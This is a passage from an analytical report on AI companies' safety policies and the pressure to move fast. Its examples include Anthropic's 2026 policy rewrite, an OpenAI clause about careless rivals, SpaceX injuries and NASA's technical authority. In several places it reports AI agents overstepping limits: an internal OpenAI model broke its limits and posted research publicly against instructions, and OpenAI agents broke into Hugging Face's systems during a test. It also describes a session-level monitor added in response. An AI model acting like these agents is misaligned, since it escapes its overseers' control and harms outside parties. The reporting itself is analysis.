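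| The founder's temperament produces both | One founder's companies behave alike in different markets, and change when the founder leaves | Companies under hired managers hurry in the same way |

### Haste without a founder or a market

Hired chief executives, rather than founders, were running Microsoft and Google when the companies hurried to release chatbots in early 2023. Two Microsoft executives attributed the hurry to customers and competitors, and neither is known to have cited a company value. These episodes suggest that competition explains the hurry better than founders' temperament does.

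NASA doesn't fit either of those explanations well. It had no founder to please and no shareholders, yet a fixed launch date encouraged its managers to keep flying, so a public promise can create production pressure even without a market.

The best evidence for temperament as the cause comes from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk defended xAI's lack of a safety department by saying that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either. Cars, rockets and chatbots have different customers and rivals, so if he was right, Musk himself is the most likely reason none of the three companies had one. Zuckerberg objected to excessive caution in his 2012 letter and reportedly did so again in 2024, when Meta faced quite different competitors.

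But investors choose which founders to fund, and they may prefer bold ones. If so, the temperament of the founders who run these companies depends partly on money. A new chief executive also doesn't change everything at once. Uber kept using a single operator in each test car after it had replaced both its founder and its values.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which calls itself a "safety-first company", dropped its best-known safety commitment in February 2026. If values decide what companies do, Anthropic should keep such commitments even when they become expensive.

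The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. The policy required stricter safeguards as models became more capable, in steps called AI Safety Levels. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the level the models had reached. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

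In a footnote to that version, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous too. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

The exception had grown by May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required the company to pause training if it lacked the necessary security. But another footnote now let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer without equivalent protection passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

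Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally. The company said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to delay development and release of "highly capable" models, initially defined as those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, in two situations. The table includes a third situation, for which the policy does not promise a delay.

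| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A rival is close, and at least one such rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

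The third situation is a commercial race with a careless competitor. One such company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. Anthropic is also released if it is unsure about its rivals, because both promises depend on clear or strong evidence about them. It acknowledged that it would often lack the information to know which situation it was in.

Anthropic did add a check on this reasoning. If the argument that rivals pose similar risks is a major reason for a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must explicitly approve the risk report. Ordinarily, the chief executive and one designated officer approve the report.

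In April 2026 Anthropic revised the policy again and described the changes as mostly clarifications. As of the July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations as well. A promise to consider a pause is much weaker than the 2023 promise, because the company can keep it without pausing.

### Why Anthropic changed it

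Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement. The first was that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The second was that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called its highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible".

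Under the 2023 policy, doubtful tests and impossible safeguards would have been reasons to pause. They justify abandoning the pause only if stopping would do harm, and Anthropic's argument that it would depends on what rivals do. If careful developers stopped while others continued, it wrote, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic called this a collective action problem, in which each company has reason to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off. It also conceded that the situation had not yet arisen, so it was responding to competition it expected, not to a particular release by a rival.

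Anthropic's representatives were more direct with journalists. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider, along with the lack of effective regulation.

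The person who led the rewrite defended it on other grounds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they wrote that they had pushed for the change for about a year and that some old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". For example, if a policy demands a particular test every three months, staff may keep repeating it when they could be designing a better one. Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule for that reason in 2024. This argument supports replacing bad requirements, but it does not by itself show why the company had to give up the promise to pause.

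The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. He thought that attributing the policy change to competitive pressure was an oversimplification, but not wrong.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and published his letter to colleagues. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. The letter is a signed, first-hand account of a gap between stated values and actions, but Sharma did not name a decision he thought wrong or explain where the pressure came from. The timing alone does not make the letter evidence about the policy.

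Rivals, politics and the models had all changed between 2023 and 2026, and Anthropic cited all three as reasons for the change. Its founders and its commitment to safety can't easily explain the timing, because the same people led the company in both years and it called itself a safety company throughout.

The company's values may still have influenced its response, because they make its mission, rather than safety, the deciding factor, which allows the argument that it must keep up with its rivals. A company that put never building a dangerous model above all else could have kept its promise despite facing the same rivals. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a general commitment to safety gives way under competition, but weaker evidence that declared values have no effect.

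Anthropic also offers some evidence that written rules matter. It says the old policy forced it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the policy's first version. If they were partly copying Anthropic, competition can also spread safeguards, though Anthropic has an interest in believing that its example worked.

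### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on what its competitors did. In April 2025 it added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

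These are real limits, and the public announcement would let outsiders object. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, though, because it applies to one company's contribution at a time. In a hypothetical example, a careless company has released a model that creates a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, and ten other companies could each add 0.2 percentage points by weakening their safeguards. Each can truthfully argue that its decision would raise the risk only from 2% to 2.2%. If all ten act on that argument, the risk rises to about 4%.

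OpenAI and Anthropic publish quite different values, but both ended up with policies that allow them to lower their own obligations if a rival is careless. The competition explanation predicts this convergence. It also resembles the race experiment, in which players tended to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so. However, neither policy requires the company to lower its obligations, and neither company is known to have announced doing so under these provisions.

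### Companies that hold back

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, which is evidence against a simple account of competition in which companies never slow down unless their rivals do. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development because of safety concerns. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development once a model reached the Critical threshold.

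In the same year, the company with "safety-first" among its values gave up a promise to pause, while a company with "urgency" among its values paused as it had promised. This fits the idea that a specific rule with a defined trigger has more effect than a general principle, but not the theory that the wording of a company's values determines its conduct.

The pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is not a clean test of this idea. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but conceded that the break-in had made them more urgent. OpenAI also gave up little by pausing. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stressed that the measures did not freeze development, and OpenAI released Astra in early September.

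Pausing to fix a safety problem does more damage to a company's competitive position when its rivals are close. If two companies each need eight weeks for a fix, one that leads its nearest rival by six months would still be about four months ahead afterwards, while one that leads by two weeks would fall six weeks behind. Competition does not determine whether the first company uses its lead for safety work or for another product, so values and temperament can have more influence there.

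A much larger decision to hold back may be coming. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Its more than two dozen sources describe models that are far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control even in internal tests. Some sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the Axios article, staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited group or stop training more powerful models.

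OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company committed to a particular delay in its answer. The doubts are probably widespread, given the number of sources, but readers cannot tell how many sources are safety staff or whether any manager has rejected their advice.

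If the companies do keep these models to themselves, they will give up sales, which is hard to explain by money alone. Holding the models back would be weaker evidence against a race for capability, because a company can use an unreleased model to write code and do research for its successor, and so may lose little ground to its rivals. Stopping training would set the company back much further, so it would be better evidence that safety had come first.

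### Grades for safety policies

If values affect how companies treat safety, a ranking of companies should show it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, grades the policies of twelve AI companies, all of which had published rules for catastrophic risks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

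Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not only due to standards that no AI company could meet.

The twelve companies had a median score of 20% for risk governance, which covers risk culture, board oversight and who makes decisions. Their median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues note that such arrangements help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other dangerous industries. They also found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

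Anthropic's first place fits the theory that values matter, since the company that most emphasises safety wrote the most thorough policy. It also fits a commercial explanation, because a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, about two months after the study appeared.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety, including matters such as current harms and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, while Meta and xAI were in the D range. These companies compete for many of the same customers and engineers, so the gap suggests that competition does not force them all to the same standard, at least in what they are willing to disclose.

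Both assessments grade documents and disclosures more than conduct. The index's reviewers rely largely on public information and on the companies' answers to a survey. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that written commitments may not reflect practice. A company that promised to pause and then broke its promise could outscore one that paused without promising to. A low governance score therefore means that a company has not told the public who can challenge a launch, though someone inside may still be able to.

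### A study of "ethics suppression"

Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School tried to study conduct more directly in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026). He defines ethics suppression as having formal ethical oversight that has little effect on a company's decisions, whereas ethics washing is adopting ethical language mainly for show. Under ethics suppression, reviewers may be sincere and competent but have too little time or no authority to delay a product. Google's reviewers of Bard would be an example, since by one manager's account they were not supposed to judge whether it should go ahead.

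Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, and looked for evidence on the following five points:

- what ethical oversight existed
- whether it could influence a decision
- how much competitive pressure the company faced
- whether staff could escalate a concern
- whether oversight kept its influence in the end

He found that at all four companies, oversight was visible but had limited authority, and competition shortened the time for review. He concluded that competition can weaken ethical oversight even where nobody openly rejects ethics.

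Frimpong's choice of companies makes that conclusion hard to test. He included only companies that faced substantial competitive pressure and had a documented controversy, internal dissent or an ethical dispute about AI. All four therefore had both the supposed cause and signs of the supposed effect before the analysis began. To test the conclusion, he would have needed to compare them with companies under less pressure, or with companies under the same pressure whose reviewers regularly delayed products.

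He also acknowledges that he coded all the material himself, used only public sources and interviewed nobody, so he could describe visible patterns but not what executives intended. He presents the study as a way to develop a theory, and the method is reasonable for that purpose.

Frimpong found less visible conflict over governance at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI. This could mean that Microsoft's reviewers had kept their influence, but he took it as a sign that even a company with mature oversight is exposed to the same pressure. If open conflict and its absence both support the theory, the study could not have produced evidence against it. Frimpong also did not compare the companies' declared values about speed, so his findings cannot show whether a company with different values would have resisted the pressure better.

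## Can moving fast make a product safer?

Rivals or investors can push a company to release products early. Defenders of speed say an early release often isn't the more dangerous choice, because users find faults that testers miss. They add that people can die because of a delay when the product would have prevented harm.

### Learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, makes the fullest case for iterative deployment, arguing that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap from systems that solved toy problems to one that changed the world. Developers could prepare for such a leap only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems,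 and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

A later post, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), gives an example. Staff had begun using an internal model that could work unattended for very long periods. It kept working where earlier models stopped, and it sometimes broke its limits in ways OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session rather than one action at a time. When OpenAI re-ran a small set of tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

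This is good evidence, though from the company itself, that use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for releasing products quickly to the public, because the users were employees whose access OpenAI could cut off. Even so, one failure reached the outside world when the model posted some research results on a public website after OpenAI had told it to share them only internally. OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it. No harm came of that, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous method either.

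Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in its 2025 post. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is indisputable evidence of immediate danger. A company can learn from use without adopting that burden of proof, since it could require positive evidence of safety each time it gives more people access.

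In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's post was strong given its assumptions but disagreed with several of them. The post's argument depends heavily on each model being similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI calls such lessons "useful but not definitive" for future systems. For example, controls designed to check single actions were no longer enough once its long-running model could pursue a goal through a long series of actions.

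### Brakes, rockets and the cost of waiting

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and former OpenAI director, argues more broadly in his book *Superagency* (2025), written with Greg Beato, that innovation and safety reinforce each other. In an interview published by AI News (2025), he said that cars can go faster today partly because engineers developed better brakes, airbags, bumpers and seat belts. "Innovation isn't just unsafe, it actually leads to safety," he said. Hoffman supports "intelligent regulation", but he considers it more important to give everyone AI tools and respond to users' feedback.

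He is right that safety devices are innovations too, and that a company learns little about a product it never releases. But his example doesn't show that higher speeds lead to better brakes. It shows that better brakes allow higher speeds, and drivers need those brakes before they speed up. It also took federal rules, as well as accidents, to put seat belts in every American car. The rules required them in new cars from 1968, decades after cars had become common.

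SpaceX learns from failure by flying prototypes of its Starship rocket without a crew and expecting to lose some of them. When the first full flight test ended in an explosion in April 2023, the company said that success in such a test came from what it learned.

Testing a part until it breaks works because it shows how much the part can withstand. Suppose engineers calculate that a new fuel tank will burst at a pressure of 10 bar, and a flight requires it to hold 6 bar. If they test it only to 6 bar, it passes, and they still believe the margin is 4 bar. If they keep raising the pressure and the tank bursts at 7 bar, they learn in an afternoon that the margin is only 1 bar and that their calculations are wrong.

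An explosion is also hard to ignore, unlike the O-ring damage that NASA came to accept. NASA could not have planned to learn from losing a shuttle, because even the first flight carried two astronauts.

When a product prevents harm, the best argument for speed is that delay allows more of that harm to happen. Suppose a tool that catches dangerous prescriptions would prevent 10 deaths a month, and its makers want three more months of tests. Waiting would mean 30 deaths that the tool could have prevented. Suppose also that the tool has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 100 patients before anyone noticed, and that the tests would have a 50% chance of finding it. The tests would then save 2.5 lives on average, so hospitals should start using the tool now. Waiting would be better only if the fault would kill more than 1,200 people.

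The same argument applies to self-driving cars if they are safer than human drivers. However, the estimate of lives saved often comes from the company that would profit from an early launch. The argument also has little bearing on many disputed AI products. For example, nobody has suggested that people would have died if xAI had spent longer on Grok's image tools.

### What the surveys of software teams found

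DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade about how often they release changes and how often those changes fail. It measures throughput by how quickly and how often a team gets changes to users. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share made only because something has broken.

According to DORA, the best teams did well on both throughput and stability by 2015, and it still maintains that the two go together for most teams. Smaller releases help explain this. When something breaks after a yearly release of 2,000 changes, any of them could be responsible, whereas a team that releases 10 changes a day has only 10 to check and can undo them quickly. Releasing this often depends on automated tests, so a manager who skips tests to meet a deadline is not following the same practice.

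The results became less favourable once programmers began using AI tools. Google Cloud reported that in the 2024 survey a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. DORA measured the effects differently in the two years, so their sizes are not comparable. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that the pattern did not surprise him because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

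The 2025 report still calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because two groups of teams, with about 40% of respondents, did well on both. But another 15% of respondents were on slow teams with stable systems and good products. Teams can therefore be both fast and stable, but they don't need to be fast to be stable, and a survey taken at one moment can't show that speeding up would make a team more stable.

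DORA also tested a modern version of "move fast and break things", the idea that faults matter less because AI lets teams repair them quickly, and found no evidence for it. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout, whether or not teams used AI heavily.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to costs and returns rather than a new survey. DORA expects most organisations to go through a temporary period of instability and lower productivity while staff learn to check generated code and testing catches up with the volume of code. InfoQ (2026) reports on what DORA calls an "instability tax" and quotes the guide's warning that its calculations are a "high-uncertainty estimate".

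The worst of the instability may be passing. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analysed more than 22 million automated runs that built and tested software in August 2026. Success rates for the main version of teams' code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures sooner, but most teams were not delivering faster. The data come from CircleCI, which sells tools for this kind of testing.

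None of these figures measures harm to the public. DORA counts a release as failed if it needs immediate repair, so a chatbot that slowly made its users dependent on it could have no failed releases.

### Decisions that can be undone

Amazon's preference for speed relies on a distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions, which its founder, Jeff Bezos, explained in his letter to shareholders for 2015. He called irreversible decisions one-way doors and said that companies should make them slowly, after wide consultation. Small groups can quickly make reversible decisions, which he called two-way doors. Bezos worried that large companies treat every decision as irreversible and become slow. He added that companies that treat every decision as reversible tend to die before they grow large.

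A launch that a company can reverse may still do irreversible harm to its customers. For example, a robot maker can switch off its robots overnight but cannot undo an injury. Sometimes the company cannot reverse the release either. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can keep and modify a copy.

The harm that a faulty product does before its maker corrects it depends on four quantities:

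*harm = N × p × (d + r)*

Here *N* is the number of uses a day, *p* is the chance that one use causes harm, *d* is the number of days before the company notices, and *r* is the number of further days it takes to decide to withdraw the product and do so. Exposing few people keeps *N* small. Visible failures shorten *d*, and being able to withdraw the product quickly shortens *r*. But if nobody is obliged to act on what the company learns, a known fault can stay on a list for years, so *r* has no limit.

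"Move fast" can mean noticing and correcting faults sooner, which reduces harm, or releasing a product to everyone before its faults have had time to appear, which increases harm. A company may be quick at one and slow at the other. OpenAI was quick at both with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

### A release to 1% of users

Suppose a new version of a chatbot causes a certain harm once in every 100,000 conversations, and the service handles 100 million conversations a day. A full release would cause 1,000 cases a day. If the company first releases the new version to 1% of users, there would be 10 cases a day, or 70 in a week, which may be enough to reveal the fault before most users encounter it.

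Now suppose the harm takes a month to show, as it might if the chatbot were gradually persuading people to stop taking a medicine. The company sees no harm in the one-week trial and releases the version to everyone, even though those 70 people have already been harmed or soon will be.

| Plan | Cases in the first 30 days |
|---|---|
| Full release at once | 30,000 |
| 1% for a week, then everyone | 23,070 |
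| 1% for the whole 30 days | 300 |

The week-long trial prevents less than a quarter of the cases, and it may make the company more confident than it would have been without a trial. The third plan prevents 99% of them, but it requires the company to wait a month with no sign that anything is wrong, which someone who values momentum would find hard to defend in a meeting.

Reports of visible harm can also get lost among other complaints. If 1 in 10 of the people harmed reports it, the 1% release brings in one relevant report a day. If 1 in 1,000 conversations leads to a complaint, that report arrives with about 1,000 others. Staff will probably miss the pattern unless someone is assigned to look for it.

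Like a shortened test, a small release can miss a very rare harm. If the harm occurred once in 100 million conversations, a month-long release to 1% of users would miss it about 74% of the time. Whether that matters depends on the severity of the harm, which could be anything from an insult to a death.

### A chatbot, a home robot and a catastrophic misuse

Iterative deployment suits a chatbot fairly well because the company runs the model on its own computers. It can release a new version to 1% of users first and restore the old one within a day. Users notice many faults, such as crashes or garbled answers, within hours. But dependence on the chatbot may take months to develop, and the people affected may give it high ratings. The company should base the length of a trial on the slowest serious harm it worries about, or look for that harm in some other way.

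Releasing a home robot in stages limits the number of people at risk but also slows down learning. Suppose a robot injures someone once in 100,000 hours of operation. If a company tests it in 100 homes for four hours a day, the robots run for 400 hours a day and injure someone every 250 days on average. A 90-day trial has about a 70% chance of seeing no injury. If the company then leases out 10,000 robots, someone is hurt every two and a half days on average.

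Near misses would give the company much more to learn from. If the robot almost hits someone 100 times for every injury it causes, the same 90-day trial should produce about 36 near misses, but they are useful only if families report them and someone counts them. The company can also limit the robot's speed and force at first, so that early failures cause bruises rather than fractures. Even then, a software update cannot fix a weak joint, and visitors and children in the house may never have agreed to take part in the trial.

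A model that could help someone build a biological weapon meets almost none of the conditions. One malicious user is enough to cause a disaster, and such people will look for ways to get access, so a small release protects the public only if the company knows who the users are. The company might learn of the misuse only after an attack, which it couldn't reverse. Even a low rate of harm wouldn't make the release safe, because a single case could kill thousands of people.

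Developers of such a model have to do most of their learning before release. OpenAI accepts this in its 2025 post. If a model's risks become unacceptable, it expects to test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI's case for learning through deployment is therefore narrower than "move fast", because it no longer supports wide release where the possible harm is greatest. Controlled testing has dangers too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

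### Injuries at SpaceX

Testing to failure is safe only if the failure destroys nothing but hardware. Even a rocket without a crew may not meet that condition, because people have to build it, prepare it and clear up afterwards. In 2025, a crane tipped over in South Texas while workers were removing the debris of a Starship that had exploded at a SpaceX test site. The crane operator jumped from the cab and broke his pelvis and wrist, according to the Texas Observer's *Worker’s Death at SpaceX Factory Followed Hundreds of Injuries in Recent Years*.

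The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited SpaceX eight times over the accident. One citation was for using a crane that nobody had inspected in the previous year. ISHN, a trade publication on workplace safety, reports that seven citations were serious and that the penalties totaled $115,850. SpaceX is contesting all the citations, so the findings are not final.

The accident was one of many at Starbase, the company's complex in the area. Between January 2022 and June 2025, SpaceX recorded 427 injuries to its own employees there, including crushed hands and partial finger amputations. The Texas Observer calculated that Starbase's injury rate in 2025 was more than five times the national average for comparable factories, and OSHA confirmed the calculation. On 15 May 2026, Jose Luis Bautista, a 25-year-old who worked for a contractor, died there. He had strapped himself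 to a beam, which fell from about 50 feet (15 metres). The sheriff's office declared his death an accident, and OSHA opened an investigation.

SpaceX has also failed to report some injuries. In its 2023 investigation, *At SpaceX, worker injuries soar in Elon Musk's rush to Mars*, Reuters found more than 600 undisclosed injuries, about two-thirds of them from years in which SpaceX had not given OSHA its annual data. SpaceX's Kennedy Space Center site did report in 2016, when it had 21.5 injuries per 100 workers, about 27 times the industry average. Reuters noted that only 50 people worked there, so a few accidents could change the rate considerably. It also found that other large space companies had failed to report in some years.

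More injuries may go unreported because workers fear punishment. TechCrunch reported on a lawsuit by Lavalle, a former SpaceX employee, who alleges that he did not claim compensation for some of his injuries because he feared retaliation. If his unproven claim is true, SpaceX had incomplete information about its injured workers even as it collected detailed measurements from its exploding rockets.

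Tom Moline, an engineer at SpaceX from 2014 to 2022, told Reuters that the company used its goal of reaching Mars as fast as possible to justify "casting aside anything that could stand in the way", including worker safety. SpaceX has defended its safety record and said it trains staff extensively. It did not answer the Texas Observer's questions about Bautista's death.

Moline links haste to injuries, but this is one former employee's opinion. The injury figures don't show that testing to failure caused the injuries, since a falling ladder or an unlit pit can hurt someone on any building site. SpaceX's factory in Hawthorne, California, has more than twice as many employees as Starbase and less than half its injury rate, so site conditions matter. The crane accident is the most direct link between an exploded rocket and an injured worker. If OSHA is right about the missing inspection, SpaceX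 could have done one without giving up its way of testing rockets.

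## What keeps a safety objection from being overruled?

A company can decide in advance who may stop a launch and what evidence they need, and lawmakers can make it expensive for the company to punish someone who objects. Each protection is weak without the other. An engineer who wins a retaliation case may receive compensation years after the robot went on sale, and an engineer with the power to stop a launch may not use it if the company can fire them for doing so.

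### NASA's technical authority

NASA had already tried to strengthen its safety staff after the Challenger accident, when investigators described a "silent safety" system that budget cuts had left without enough people, independence or authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous replacement, but found a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once robust programme.

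The board recommended a technical authority outside the shuttle programme. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Spaceflight Now published the full list of the authority's proposed powers, several of which correspond to failures before one of the two accidents.

| Power of the technical authority | What had happened without it |
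|---|---|
| It alone can waive a technical standard | The booster project's own manager waived the O-ring constraint before six flights in a row |
| It decides what counts as an anomaly | Shuttle managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance job |
| It verifies launch readiness independently | NASA's most senior launch officials did not know that Thiokol's engineers opposed the Challenger launch |
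| NASA's headquarters pays for it directly | Managers who judged the risk also had to meet the launch date |

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a detailed plan for the technical authority before the shuttle flew again. NASA conceded in its review of the board's findings that its safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence". By March 2004, it had opened an Engineering and Safety Center to provide independent testing, analysis and review. The centre could not block decisions, however, and NASA later gave technical authority to its chief engineer.

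In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and head of safety declared themselves "no-go" for the shuttle Discovery's next flight because foam might break away from parts of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch. He argued that the foam endangered the shuttle more than its crew, who could wait for rescue on the International Space Station, and that a delay would put more pressure on later flights. The two officials did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely in July.

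Griffin overruled his safety staff, so the new arrangement did not give them a veto. But he knew about their objections and had to explain in public why he disagreed, whereas NASA's top launch officials in 1986 did not know about the objections to launching Challenger. Discovery's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, just as the safe flights before Challenger didn't prove that the O-rings were sound.

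### Who can stop a launch, and who pays them

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, lists safety reviews without veto power among the industry's typical faults. After the Tempe crash, Uber let any employee request a halt to testing, but someone else could refuse the request.

Supporters of giving a safety chief the authority to stop releases sometimes ignore that a chief who answers for accidents but not for lost sales has reason to stop too many. A product manager has the opposite incentive. One compromise is to let the safety chief's refusal stand unless the chief executive overrules it in writing and sends the reasons to the board. The company can still launch, but the chief executive and the board can't later claim they didn't know of the objection.

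A safety chief has little real power if the product manager sets the chief's pay or decides whether to keep the position. For this reason, the board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted NASA headquarters to fund the technical authority. But a safety office with a separate reporting line may be the last to hear of a strange test result, because engineers tend to mention such things to the people they work with. The board also wanted the authority to own NASA's hazard reports, so that it would not depend on the shuttle programme for information.

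### Error budgets

Even when someone has the power to stop work, people still argue about whether a result is bad enough to use it. Engineers who run large websites have a similar argument whenever developers want to release something new. Site reliability engineering, a discipline developed at Google for keeping online services available, has a method for settling much of that argument in advance.

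The company sets a target for each service, such as working 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% is the error budget, which allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days. Developers may release new features while some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, launches stop until the service meets its target again.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) allows a game to fail 1,000 of the million requests it receives in four weeks. If it fails more, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. If a single incident causes more than 200 failures, the team must write a postmortem on what went wrong and commit to at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the count.

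Under the policy, an engineer who wants to stop a release does not need to show that it is dangerous, because the record of recent failures is enough to stop it. The policy also gives developers a reason to be careful, since a sloppy release uses up minutes of allowed downtime that they may want for a later one.

The rule is hardest to keep after a large failure. If one outage uses up a month's error budget in a day, applying the rule strictly would freeze releases for a month, and Google Cloud (2018) admits that "in practice, this may not be acceptable". It advises the team to at least slow its releases drastically. According to Google's *Implementing SLOs*, error budgets work only if everyone with a stake in the product has approved the target and the organisation has committed in writing to act on the budget.

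According to a standard textbook on the subject, error budgets remove politics from negotiations between developers and reliability engineers. Kroll and colleagues disagree, because they think the politics happens in an earlier meeting, where engineers persuade executives to value a reputation for reliability over the next launch. Executives often keep the power to override the budget, but using it is deliberately burdensome and requires a postmortem.

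### Could a company budget harm in the same way?

A robot maker could adopt an error budget by setting a maximum injury rate and stopping all software releases whenever its robots exceeded it, but the usual case for error budgets is harder to apply to robots. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* starts from the premise that perfect reliability is the wrong target for almost everything, but names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. A robot arm in a kitchen is more like a brake than a website because its failures can injure people.

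A limit on serious injuries would also stop releases only after someone had been badly hurt. If 10,000 home robots each work four hours a day, they run for 1.2 million hours in 30 days. A limit of one serious injury per 10 million hours would allow 0.12 injuries in that time. The company would normally see none, and a single injury would use up more than eight months' allowance.

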